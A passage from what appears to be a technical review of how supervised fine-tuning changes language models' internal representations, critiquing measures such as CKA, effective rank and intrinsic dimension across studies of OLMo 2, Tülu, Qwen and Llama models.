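Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed how easily the score can fall when nothing of importance has changed. Take two identical copies of a representation, keep a subset $S$ of the inputs where it is in one copy, and push all the other inputs a distance $c$ in any one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the copies approaches

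$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean squared length of all inputs}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of inputs in $S$ and PR is the participation ratio. The formula also covers a single outlier, because after centring it makes no difference whether one input moves away from the rest or the rest move away from it. In the four-input example the limit is $\tfrac13 \times 1 \times \sqrt2 = 0.47$. For an input of typical length among 10,000, with a participation ratio of 100, it is about 0.001. A linear probe that puts no weight on the direction of the push would read every feature exactly as before.

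They confirmed this on an image classifier. They moved a group of images away from the others in a direction that kept the classes just as separable. CKA between the original and moved versions fell close to 0, but the same linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy. They then retrained the network to reach chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy started at 85.9% and stayed at 85.4% or above whether they raised or lowered the similarity between all layers. It was 85.5% when they made the grid of layer-by-layer scores look like a Christmas tree.

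Davari and colleagues say that some of the transformations they use to change CKA may not arise in many applications, but a milder version seems quite likely in SFT. If training shifts the representations of all chat-format prompts in a common direction and leaves those of plain text where they were, CKA on a mixture of the two will fall, even if every feature remains readable within each group. Measuring CKA separately on each group would reveal this.

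Similarity scores can also be high when the features differ. Davari and colleagues compared an image network trained normally with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was high, yet the filters looked completely different and probes trained on those layers differed in accuracy. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey, found little work relating similarity scores to model behaviour. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, however, both CKA and Procrustes distance tracked behaviour better than canonical correlation analysis.

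Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures at once, and Billa cites their results as the reason for reporting both CKA and Procrustes distance. In all 190 of Billa's runs with standard training, the two measures agreed on whether change increased or decreased with depth. This agreement supports the trend across layers but doesn't show what kind of change took place. When fine-tuning overwrites the weak feature $b/3$, CKA is 0.99, which indicates almost no change, while Procrustes distance is 0.45. But shrinking a full-strength $b$ to a third gives nearly the same Procrustes distance, 0.46, so researchers have to train a probe for the feature to tell whether it was lost or only weakened.

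## Comparing released base and fine-tuned models layer by layer

In a study presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, Zhao and colleagues examined whether SFT preserves, compresses or displaces the information in pre-trained features. They ran most of these measures side by side on released models, comparing each base model with a fine-tuned version.

They also used dataset entropy, the entropy of the pooled matrix, and would interpret a fall in it as a sign that SFT had pulled different texts closer together. Their spectral measures give a fair test of compression because, if SFT compresses representations, the entropies and the effective rank at any given layer should be lower after SFT than before.

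### The models and the inputs

Isolating the effect of SFT requires two checkpoints that differ only by SFT, and such pairs are rare. Zhao and colleagues surveyed nine model families. The official chat versions of LLaMA, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek were all trained further after SFT, with either reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Pythia has no official chat version. That left OLMo 2, at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B v0.1. *Mistral 7B* (2023) describes that model's Instruct version as a simple, preliminary demonstration, fine-tuned on public instruction datasets.

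The OLMo 2 pairs are less clear-cut because Zhao and colleagues describe the fine-tuned models inconsistently. In their main text, they write that they used the SFT versions, but in their survey they list "OLMo-2-Instruct" and label it pure SFT. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases several fine-tuned OLMo 2 checkpoints at each of the three larger sizes (Ai2, *OLMo 2 0325 32B*). At 32B, the SFT model had supervised fine-tuning only (Ai2, *OLMo 2 0325 32B SFT*), while the Instruct model had supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO and a round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (Ai2, *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct*).

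If they measured the Instruct models, their results mix the effects of three kinds of training. The SFT and Instruct checkpoints certainly behave differently. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports a win rate of 16.9% for the 32B SFT model on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers, and 42.8% for the Instruct model. If the results do mix these effects, SFT alone probably changed the hidden states less than the paper reports, though the later stages could also have undone some of its effects.

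The base models had also been trained on instructions before SFT. Walsh and colleagues finished pre-training the 7B, 13B and 32B models with a "mid-training" stage, whose data included FLAN, a large collection of instruction data, and the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K's test questions, the 32B base model scores 78.8 according to Ai2's model card, and the SFT model scores 78.4 according to the technical report, although the SFT model was tested in a chat format. The base model had little left to learn about such problems from SFT, so one would expect its hidden states to change only slightly. A base model that had never seen instructions might change more.

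Differences in training also complicate comparisons between model sizes. For SFT, Walsh and colleagues chose a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the 7B model, 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 13B and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the 32B. They trained the 7B and 13B models on 939,104 prompts, and the 1B and 32B on a slightly different set of 866,138. If the 32B model changes less than the 7B, the reason could be its size or its learning rate, which was a fifth as large.

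For inputs, Zhao and colleagues used seven public datasets:

- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions
- GSM8K, school mathematics
- HumanEval, programming problems
- IFEval, instructions whose fulfilment a program can check
- MT-Bench, two-turn conversations
- ToxiGen, toxic and harmless statements about minority groups
- WikiText, Wikipedia articles

They report computing the token-level measures on 100 texts each from MMLU, GSM8K, WikiText and IFEval, and the pooled measures on 1,000 texts from every dataset. But HumanEval has only 164 problems and MT-Bench 80 conversations, so the second number can't be right for those two. Their matrices must be much smaller, which lowers the maximum effective rank.

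They don't mention wrapping the texts in the chat format that SFT uses. If they used plain text, their measurements may understate how much SFT changes hidden states on chat prompts, since fine-tuning can change hidden states most on text like its training data, as Merchant and colleagues found with BERT.

### Small differences until the last few layers

In OLMo2-32B, which has 64 layers, CKA between the base and the fine-tuned model stays above 0.98 up to about layer 56. It then falls over the last eighth of the network, to about 0.94 at the final layer. By this measure, the early layers are just as stable as the middle layers, from 20% to 80% of the depth, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the stable ones.

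The sample size isn't inflating these scores. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated representations that each used 100 directions equally would have a CKA of about 0.09.

A CKA of 0.94 is hard to reconcile with the claim that new information overwrites old features wholesale in the top layers. It shows that the dominant geometry survived, but not what happened to weaker features. In the four-input example, shrinking $b$ to 68% of its size gives a CKA of about 0.94, but so does replacing $b$ with $ab$ when $b$ starts out half as strong as $a$ (the exact value is $16/17$).

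Mean shift has a similar profile but rises more sharply at the end, staying below 1 for most layers and passing 12 over the last five. Zhao and colleagues give this as part of the 32B example, but they count 35 layers with low shift out of 40, which fits the 13B model.

Some of that rise is expected, because hidden states get longer with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base across the layers it analysed. A shift that stayed proportional to the hidden states would grow by the same factor. Growth of that size is probably not enough to explain a jump from below 1 to above 12 in five layers, unless OLMo 2's hidden states lengthen unusually fast in its last layers.

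Whether a shift of 12 is large depends on the length of the hidden states, which the paper indicates only indirectly. In the last layers, the largest singular value of a single model's matrix rises above 500. For an uncentred matrix with $n$ rows, this value is at least $\sqrt{n}$ times the length of the average row. So if the value is close to 500 and comes from a pooled matrix of 1,000 texts, the average hidden state has a length of at most $500/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 16, and a shift of 12 would be very large. Dividing the shift by the typical hidden-state length at each layer would have shown its relative size directly.

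A large shift combined with a CKA of 0.94 looks more like the offset in the four-input example than like replacement. The fine-tuned model seems to add roughly the same vector to every text's hidden state while leaving the differences between texts mostly unchanged. This constant need not affect a linear probe, but it might affect the later layers. Shifting every hidden state towards the style of an assistant's answer would be one simple way for SFT to change the output.

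### A bottleneck that is already in the base model

Zhao and colleagues also computed the spectral measures for each model separately. When plotted against depth, the curves for the base and fine-tuned models nearly coincide.

The base and fine-tuned models have the same three stages. The first is an abrupt change between the embedding layer and layer 1, and the second is a long plateau. In OLMo2-13B, effective rank on the plateau is about 0.05 on the scale of the plot. The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, reaches a minimum of about 45. In the third stage, roughly the last fifth of the layers, effective rank falls below 0.01 while the largest singular value rises sharply. Zhao and colleagues call this stage an information bottleneck, which compresses features into a few strong directions to produce the output.

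That may be a good description of how the model works, but it isn't evidence that SFT compresses anything. The collapse is a difference between the middle and late layers of one model. If SFT compressed representations, the base and fine-tuned models would differ at the same layer, and in the plots they barely do. Since the base model has the same bottleneck, pre-training must have created it. The compression hypothesis fails the test that Zhao and colleagues set themselves, or at least gets very little support from it.

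Other work on models without SFT also finds narrow late layers. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) fed random 512-token prompts to checkpoints from Pythia's pre-training. Prompt entropy was flat across layers at first, but the model increasingly compressed near the final layers as training went on. *ShiftRAG* (2026) measured the effective rank of token representations in Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B before adapting them for document retrieval. The rank fell with depth or stayed low in the deeper layers of all four models.

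Several studies report the opposite shape. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that prompt entropy in Pythia dips in the middle layers, and *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it falls towards the middle layers and rises again towards the output. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that representations are compressed between about 20% and 85% of the model's depth and expand again in the last 15%.

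The likely reason is that these studies measure a different matrix, with one row per token. The oversized state of the beginning marker dominates this matrix in the middle layers. Near the end of the network, the other tokens' states grow, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the marker's state goes from more than 1,000 times their size to less than 10 times, so the entropy rises again. Zhao and colleagues calculated effective rank from the pooled matrix, where averaging dilutes the marker. This can't fully explain the difference, because *ShiftRAG* also used token representations and found low rank late in the network. The difference matters little for the dispute about SFT, as long as researchers compare the two models at the same layer and with the same kind of matrix.

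Low entropy is also poor evidence that features have been lost, because strongly compressed hidden states can still be easy to decode. In the experiments of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, linear probes for question answering and sentiment did best at 25% to 75% of the depth, where compression was strongest. Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 tasks that use hidden states to classify, cluster or rank texts, and some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* partly differs, as it found the cleanest separation of meaning from wording in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise.

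The matching curves do not prove that SFT left the spectrum unchanged. On a plot where the plateau sits at 0.05, a fall from 0.008 to 0.005 in the last layers would be almost invisible, even though more than a third of the effective directions there would be lost. The two models differ most in the late layers, where differences are also hardest to see on the plot. A table of the ratio between the two models at each layer would be more informative.

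### The scale of the effective rank, and the missing centring

The plotted values can't be effective ranks as Zhao and colleagues define them, because their formula is the exponential of an entropy, which is never negative, so the result is never below 1. A value of 0.05 must therefore be a fraction of some maximum, which they don't name. If they divided by the 1,000 inputs, the plateau is at about 50 directions and the collapse is to fewer than 10. If they divided by the 5,120 dimensions of the 13B model, the plateau is at about 256 and the collapse is to fewer than about 51. The shape of the curve is the same either way, but the size of the bottleneck differs about fivefold.

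The missing centring is more serious, because it makes the average hidden state count as a direction of its own. Let $m$ be the share of the total squared length that belongs to the average. If the average is at right angles to the variation around it, the two versions of effective rank are related by

$$r_{\text{raw}} = e^{h(m)}\; r_{\text{centred}}^{\,1-m}, \qquad h(m) = -m\ln m - (1-m)\ln(1-m)$$

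If the centred effective rank stays at 100, the raw effective rank is 46 when the average holds 30% of the total and 7 when it holds 70%. That is a sixfold fall with no change in how the texts differ from one another, and the collapse in the plots is about that size (from 0.05 to below 0.01). An average that grows towards the output could therefore produce much of the late bottleneck by itself.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) shows how large the effect can get. It examined last-token hidden states for 169 demographic groups in a 32-layer language model. The average state was 95% as long as the individual states were on average, so the shared direction accounts for about 90% of the total squared length if the states have similar lengths. Without centring, which means subtracting the average state, the hidden states look almost one-dimensional. After centring, the three strongest components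 held only 31%, 20% and 12% of the remaining variance. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) treats centring as necessary for the same reason, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B.

The plateau is almost too high for an uncentred matrix. If random pairs of OLMo 2's pooled states had an average cosine of 0.86, the lowest value among the representative models of Holmström and colleagues, $m$ would be about 0.86. Under the entropy bound that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues derived for one dominant direction, the raw effective rank of 1,000 texts could then be at most about 4, or 0.004 after division by 1,000. OLMo 2's pooled states may be less aligned than those of other models, or the calculation may differ from the published formula, for instance by centring the matrix. Others can check this using the code that Zhao and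 colleagues have released.

The lack of centring affects the comparison between the two models less than it affects the shape of either curve. The average vector lowers the raw effective rank according to its share of the total length, regardless of its direction. SFT could therefore move the average a long way, as the mean shift suggests, and leave the raw effective rank unchanged by turning the average without lengthening it. A longer average could also hide an increase in the centred effective rank. Near-identical raw curves make a large change in the centred spectrum less likely, but they don't rule it out.

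### What the seed check and the t-test can show

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with different random seeds and report a t-test with $p < 0.01$, to confirm that the differences come from SFT, not noise in the random initialisation. It is unclear what initialisation they mean, because SFT starts from the base model's weights and each released pair consists of two finished checkpoints. Running the same text through fixed weights gives the same hidden states every time, apart from rounding.

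For released checkpoints, then, the seeds can only have varied the choice or processing of the texts. The paper's *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) mentions means across runs and the same t-test but doesn't define a run. A significant result would show that the difference doesn't depend on which texts were drawn, but with only one fine-tuned model per pair, it can't show that a second round of SFT, on other data or with another learning rate, would produce the same profile over the layers. It also wouldn't show that the difference is large. Two models with different weights never have exactly the same hidden states, so with 1,000 texts even a trivial difference could pass the test.

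It would help to know how much two models differ when nothing important separates them, and the OLMo 2 release includes checkpoints that could be used to measure this. Walsh and colleagues ran the 32B model's mid-training on 100 billion tokens three times, with the data in different orders, and merged the results with those of a longer run. Ai2 offers the unmerged checkpoints for download. If two of the three reordered runs have a CKA of 0.99 at the last layer, then the 0.94 between the base and fine-tuned models shows a larger change than data order produces, but if they have a CKA of 0.95, SFT has changed that layer little more than reordering the data does. Mid-training covers far more text than SFT, so this baseline would overstate the noise, but it would be better than none.

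### How far the results generalise

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge two limits. They studied only dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights, and not mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. They also deliberately limited the study to SFT, leaving open how the layers change under the preference training that usually follows.

The selection is even narrower than that, because four of the five pairs come from one developer. OLMo 2 also has an unusual design, which, according to Walsh and colleagues, normalises the output of each attention and MLP sublayer before adding it to the residual stream, whereas earlier OLMo models normalised the input. A learned scale therefore sets how much each sublayer can add, which may partly explain why the hidden states grow in the last layers. Mistral-7B is the only model from outside the OLMo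 2 family, and all the figures Zhao and colleagues quote in their text for these measures come from OLMo 2. Their other experiments, on weight changes, next-token readouts, layer swaps and selective tuning, also rely on OLMo 2.

Released pairs from other developers show no consistent direction of change. Skean and colleagues compared Llama3-8B with two versions adapted to produce text embeddings. The version with only unsupervised training had higher prompt entropy than the original, and the version that also had supervised fine-tuning had lower. Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra mathematical pre-training and then fine-tuning on worked reasoning, had higher prompt entropy than Qwen 2.5. In *ShiftRAG*, models that other teams had trained for both retrieval and generation had a lower effective rank in the deeper layers than the models they started from. Each of these pairs differs in more than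 SFT: the Llama versions also attend to text in both directions, the Qwen model was trained on a great deal of new mathematics, and the retrieval models had a second objective. Attributing a rise or fall to SFT requires training runs in which everything else stays fixed.

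## Whether effective rank rises or falls during fine-tuning

Checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run differ only in how long training has lasted, so they make a cleaner comparison than released pairs. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model through SFT and the two stages after it, and found that its effective rank rose steadily during SFT. This is the main evidence against the idea that SFT simply compresses representations. Other teams report a fall, an early dip followed by a rise, or almost no change, but they measured different hidden states on different texts.

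### The same measure during pre-training

Li and colleagues ran passages of up to 512 tokens from FineWeb, a corpus of cleaned web pages, through each checkpoint and computed effective rank and αReQ from the last token's final-layer hidden states. They started with the pre-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia.

Effective rank collapsed at the start, while the learning rate was still increasing and the models wrote repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold in the "entropy-seeking" phase, as the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. It fell again in the later "compression-seeking" phase, when the models made most of their improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions.

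A falling effective rank therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is losing anything. Across the checkpoints of each Pythia model from 1 to 12 billion parameters, the correlation between effective rank and accuracy on SciQ was between −0.64 and −0.89, so checkpoints with lower effective rank tended to be more accurate.

They also analysed a toy model that reproduces these phases, a linear network trained by gradient descent on the usual next-token loss. Under their simplifying assumptions, each singular value of the feature matrix changes at the rate

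$$|\dot\sigma_i| = \eta\,|g_i|\,\sigma_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ measures how closely the current prediction errors line up with direction $i$. If every $g_i$ were the same, all the singular values would grow by the same factor and effective rank would stay put. In practice the errors line up unevenly. The network first separates the frequent tokens, which spreads the features out. The rare tokens come later and have to share existing directions, because there are fewer dimensions than tokens. When Li and colleagues made all tokens equally frequent, or removed the shortage of dimensions, the contraction disappeared.

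SFT has the same loss, a similarly skewed vocabulary and the same shortage of dimensions. The toy model allows both expansion and contraction under these conditions, so it doesn't predict which one SFT will produce.

### A steady rise in one post-training chain

For post-training, Li and colleagues used Tülu 3.1, an open recipe that takes Llama 3.1 8B through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. They reran SFT and DPO with the published settings to get intermediate checkpoints. Effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR. αReQ fell during SFT and DPO, as expected if the spectrum was becoming flatter.

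Nearly all the change in effective rank came from SFT and DPO. The plot of the whole chain covers 700 to 1,200 directions, out of 4,096 dimensions, while Li and colleagues plot RLVR on a scale from 1,110 to 1,170, so the fall during RLVR was roughly 5% at most.

If SFT had compressed this model's features into fewer dimensions, effective rank should have fallen. The result is good evidence against compression in the last layer on ordinary web text. It is much weaker evidence about displacement, because a model could lose old features while gaining more new ones. It also doesn't establish that there are new features, since effective rank also rises when training strengthens weak features or weakens dominant ones.

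Li and colleagues suggest that the extra directions help the model memorise particular instructions and responses, which improves its fit to data like the training data but makes it less robust on other data. To test this, they took checkpoints from different points in OLMo 2 1B's pre-training and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of assistant conversations. With longer pre-training, the loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations fell, but the loss on AlpacaFarm, a different instruction dataset, rose. They also fine-tuned the same checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had another language model compare the two versions' answers to a set of chat prompts. The Anthropic-HH version's win rate fell from 14% to 9% with longer pre-training.

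I don't think this experiment can carry much of the argument.

This experiment varied the length of pre-training, not how far SFT raised effective rank, and Li and colleagues relate the win rate to the base model's effective rank. Trillions of extra training tokens also change many other things. The win rate is relative, so a drop from 14% to 9% could mean that the AlpacaFarm version got better. Li and colleagues interpret the drop only as a sign that the judge found the two versions easier to tell apart. A more direct test would start from one base model, vary the SFT, and check whether larger rises in effective rank accompany larger losses on other data.

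Li and colleagues showed that the weak directions counted by effective rank matter in base models, by deleting them and testing the models on SciQ. With its fifty strongest directions kept, Pythia-1B still scored only 32%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They ran this test on pre-trained models, not fine-tuned ones, so the directions that SFT adds could still be mostly noise.

They describe their findings as primarily correlational. The post-training result also comes from one chain, with a single training run per stage. The error bars show variation across text samples. The three pre-training phases also appeared in intermediate layers, but the post-training values describe the last layer, where one would expect SFT to have an unusually large effect.

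### Intrinsic dimension

Several studies of fine-tuning report intrinsic dimension instead of effective rank. This is the number of coordinates needed to say where a point lies within the cloud of hidden states. Points on a circle have intrinsic dimension 1, because an angle is enough to locate each of them, but effective rank 2, because the circle extends equally in two directions. (The name has another use: in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), it refers to how few parameters fine-tuning needs to adjust.)

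Janapati and Ji (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, estimated it with a method called TwoNN. For each hidden state, TwoNN takes the distance $r_1$ to the nearest other hidden state and the distance $r_2$ to the second nearest, and computes $\mu = r_2/r_1$. If the points are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional region, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, and it follows that

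$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

The estimate is the $d$ that best fits the observed ratios. In two dimensions, the median ratio is $2^{1/2} = 1.41$. In 20 dimensions it is $2^{1/20} = 1.035$, so the second neighbour is typically only 3.5% further away than the first.

The resulting numbers are far smaller than effective ranks. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values of 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 hidden dimensions, compared with the hundreds of directions in the Tülu models. The two can both be correct because a curved 20-dimensional surface can span a thousand directions.

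Intrinsic dimension is also a poor test of compression in the geometric sense. Suppose the features $a$ and $b$ from the four-input example vary continuously and fine-tuning shrinks $b$ to a third of its size. Locating a point still takes two coordinates, so the intrinsic dimension stays at 2 while the effective rank falls to 1.38. The estimated intrinsic dimension would drop only if $b$ became so small that it hardly affected the distances between neighbouring points.

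Janapati and Ji fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B with LoRA on eight tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions. Each run made 15 passes over 1,000 examples of one task. After each pass, they measured the intrinsic dimension of the last prompt token's representations at every layer. It sometimes fell at first but then generally rose, on both training and validation prompts, and changed most in the later layers.

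Much of that rise came after the models began to overfit, which usually happened beyond four epochs. This fits the suggestion that extra dimensions come from memorising examples. In a second experiment, with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B added, Janapati and Ji stopped training after four epochs. Accuracy had improved on every task, but the dimension, averaged over layers, tasks and models, was only 0.57 higher than in the base models.

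Their main finding is that fine-tuned models have a lower intrinsic dimension than models doing in-context learning, where the prompt includes worked examples and the weights stay fixed. The gap arose because adding five or ten examples to the prompt raised the base models' dimension by about 13, not because SFT lowered it. Changing the prompt can therefore affect dimension far more than fine-tuning does, so comparing a base model with a fine-tuned model in a different prompt format is close to worthless.

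Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, also found that dimension increased after fine-tuning. They measured the hidden states at the last token of 9,181 MMLU questions. In Llama-3-8B, the dimension peaked near layer 16, at 14 in the base model, 16.5 with five worked examples in the prompt and 21 after fine-tuning with LoRA. It fell sharply over the next three layers. In the second half of the fine-tuned model, the hidden states formed clusters that matched the answer letters more closely than the base model's did. Fine-tuning can therefore raise the dimension in a model's middle layers while the model still groups inputs by answer near the output, much as the bottleneck argument predicts.

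The two studies disagree about whether fine-tuning or in-context learning gives the higher dimension, even for the same model and dataset. This may be partly because Doimo and colleagues used a different estimator, which compares the distances to the 16th and 32nd neighbours and so measures dimension at a coarser scale. The choice of worked examples may explain more of the disagreement. Janapati and Ji drew them at random for each prompt, which adds variation unrelated to the question, whereas Doimo and colleagues took them from a set of five per subject. Both studies find that SFT itself leaves the dimension about the same or raises it.

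*Less is More* (2025) reports the opposite for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after further training on MultiWOZ, a dataset of dialogues. The local intrinsic dimension, estimated separately around each token representation, fell on MultiWOZ but hardly changed on Wikipedia or Reddit text. The model was trained to fill in masked words, so this isn't SFT in the usual sense. Still, it clearly shows that the text used for measurement can determine whether a study finds compression or no change.

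### A reported collapse over four stages

The strongest claim that fine-tuning lowers effective rank comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on general instructions, mathematics, code and safety refusals in turn. After each stage, they ran the same 12,000 prompts and reference responses through the model, subtracted the mean from the resulting representations, and divided their effective rank by the number of hidden dimensions. They also trained each checkpoint briefly on a new task to see how well it could still learn.

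| Checkpoint | Normalised effective rank | CKA with the base model | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 1.00 | 71.0 |
| After general SFT | 0.71 | 0.93 | 69.4 |
| After mathematics | 0.66 | 0.86 | 66.8 |
| After code | 0.63 | 0.80 | 64.9 |
| After safety | 0.58 | 0.72 | 60.7 |
| After a short general refresh | 0.64 | 0.78 | 65.2 |

Taken at face value, the measurements show that the first round of SFT lowered effective rank by only 4%, and that most of the fall came from the narrower stages that followed. General instruction data lowered effective rank when training started from the base model but raised it when used as a refresh after safety tuning, so the direction of the change depends on the starting point as well as the data. Because effective rank partly recovered, the earlier fall looks more like compression than permanent loss.

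One good reason to doubt the numbers is that they are so high. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 hidden dimensions, so 0.74 means an effective rank of about 1,137. The Tülu models' effective ranks are only 17% to 29% of their dimensions. At 0.74, the strongest direction can hold at most about 8% of the variance, even if all the others are exactly equal. In hidden states, the strongest direction usually holds much more than that. Holmström and colleagues' measurements of OPT-6.7B suggest that spectra this flat are possible, but they aren't typical. Liu and colleagues describe a matrix with one row per token, whose spectrum should be even less flat unless they left out the first token's oversized state.

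The table also has no error bars and doesn't specify a layer, although Liu and colleagues say they used three random seeds for their main runs and that the collapse is concentrated in the middle and late layers. Their tables of robustness checks and statistical analyses list expected interpretations and the evidence needed instead of results. They write that the target score improves at every stage, but in their table it drops from 67.5 to 66.9 after the code stage. These figures are weak evidence that narrow stages add up to a collapse, though the idea is plausible and worth testing.

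### How the same kind of change can give either sign

Suppose that fine-tuning adds new features and leaves every old one as it was. Effective rank can then go either way. Let $r$ be the old effective rank, and let the new features take a share $q$ of the total variance, spread equally over $N$ directions that were previously unused. The new effective rank is

$$r' = e^{h(q)}\; r^{\,1-q}\; N^{\,q}, \qquad h(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

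With $r = 1000$ and $q = 0.1$, adding one new direction lowers effective rank to 694, adding about 39 leaves it unchanged, and adding 500 raises it to about 1,290. In all these cases, a linear probe could read the old features exactly as well as before.

Differences in the tuning data may explain much of the disagreement. Safety tuning could teach a model one strong distinction, whether to refuse, and so concentrate variance in a few directions. Broad instruction data could add many weak features tied to particular kinds of request. Safety tuning would then look like compression and instruction tuning like expansion, without either changing the features the model already had.

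The choice of measure can also determine whether rank appears to rise or fall. If variance is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, and fine-tuning moves 5% of it to one new direction and spreads 15% evenly over another 1,000, effective rank rises from 1,000 to about 1,307. The participation ratio falls from 1,000 to 316, because it depends much more on the strongest direction. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows how far such measures can diverge in practice, although for weight changes and not hidden states. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the SFT update's effective rank was 12% below that of random noise, its participation ratio about 50% below, and its stable rank, which depends only on the strongest direction's share, 78% below.

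### What the studies measured

| Study | Hidden states | Text | Training | Change from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Last token, last layer | Web pages | Broad SFT | Effective rank rises |
| Janapati and Ji | Last token, every layer | Prompts for the trained task | One narrow task | Intrinsic dimension may dip, then generally rises |
| Doimo and colleagues | Last token, every layer | MMLU questions | MMLU questions | Peak intrinsic dimension rises |
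| *Less is More* | Individual tokens | Dialogues, Wikipedia, Reddit | Masked words in dialogues | Intrinsic dimension falls on the dialogues only |
| Liu and colleagues | All tokens, layer not given | Prompts and responses from six domains | Four stages of SFT | Effective rank falls |

The choice of text probably matters most. FineWeb passages resemble pre-training data, and almost any word could follow the end of a passage, so the model would gain little by discarding information there. At the end of an MMLU prompt, only four letters are possible. If SFT compresses a model's representations of the task it was trained on, Li and colleagues could easily have missed it on FineWeb. Their result is still hard to reconcile with *Less is More*, where measurements on text unrelated to the training data hardly changed, though Tülu's SFT data are much broader than a set of dialogues.

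Whether effective rank rises or falls can also depend on token position and layer. A uniform style of answering can lower the effective rank of a matrix of all tokens, because that matrix includes the variation within each response, but a matrix of last prompt tokens contains no response. A rise in the middle layers, such as the one in Llama-3-8B, does not rule out a fall near the output.

Centring can change effective rank but not intrinsic dimension, which depends only on the distances between points. Differences in centring and averaging may partly explain why the OLMo 2 base and fine-tuned models have nearly identical spectra while the Tülu models don't.

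Researchers could settle whether SFT compresses representations by training copies of one base model in three ways for the same number of steps: on a narrow task with short answers, on broad instructions, and on more pre-training text. The third run is needed as a control because Altaf found that weight updates from instruction data were no more concentrated than updates from Wikipedia text. Each run needs several seeds. Researchers would then measure the centred effective rank and participation ratio at every layer on held-out examples of the narrow task and on web text, using the same prompts and token positions for each model.

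The compression account's clearest prediction is that, in the narrow run, both measures will fall on the task's own prompts by more than they do in the control. If they rise instead, the account fails under the conditions that favour it most. If they fall, the formula above can't distinguish between the old features shrinking and a few strong new ones being added, so the experiment should also track the absolute variance and linear readability of features that the base model already had.

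## How far supervised fine-tuning moves representations compared with reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence that SFT can move representations a long way comes from studies that train one copy of a model with SFT and another with reinforcement learning (RL) on the same questions. The researchers then compare both copies with the starting model. If the two copies end up equally good at the new task, learning the task can't by itself explain why one copy's representations moved further.

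### Two ways of learning the same task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool calls. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, they collected answers from stronger models (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, respectively) and kept one correct answer per question. For RL they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers from the current model and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward depended only on success at the task.

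They then ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through SFT and RL models that had similar accuracy on the new task. Similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT.

The measure is CKNNA, a variant of CKA that looks only at near neighbours. Let $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ be the centred Gram matrices of the two models, and let $N_X$ be the set of pairs $(i,j)$ in which input $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in model $X$. In its usual form,

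$$\mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in N_X\cap N_Y}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{(i,j)\in N_X}\bar K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{(i,j)\in N_Y}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

If all neighbouring pairs were about equally similar, this would simply be the share of neighbours that the two models have in common. On that reading, the SFT model kept a little over half of each paragraph's nearest neighbours and the RL model kept nearly all of them. (The formula in *RL's Razor* also restricts the denominator to shared pairs, which would ignore neighbours that fine-tuning has separated. The experiment presumably used the standard definition.)

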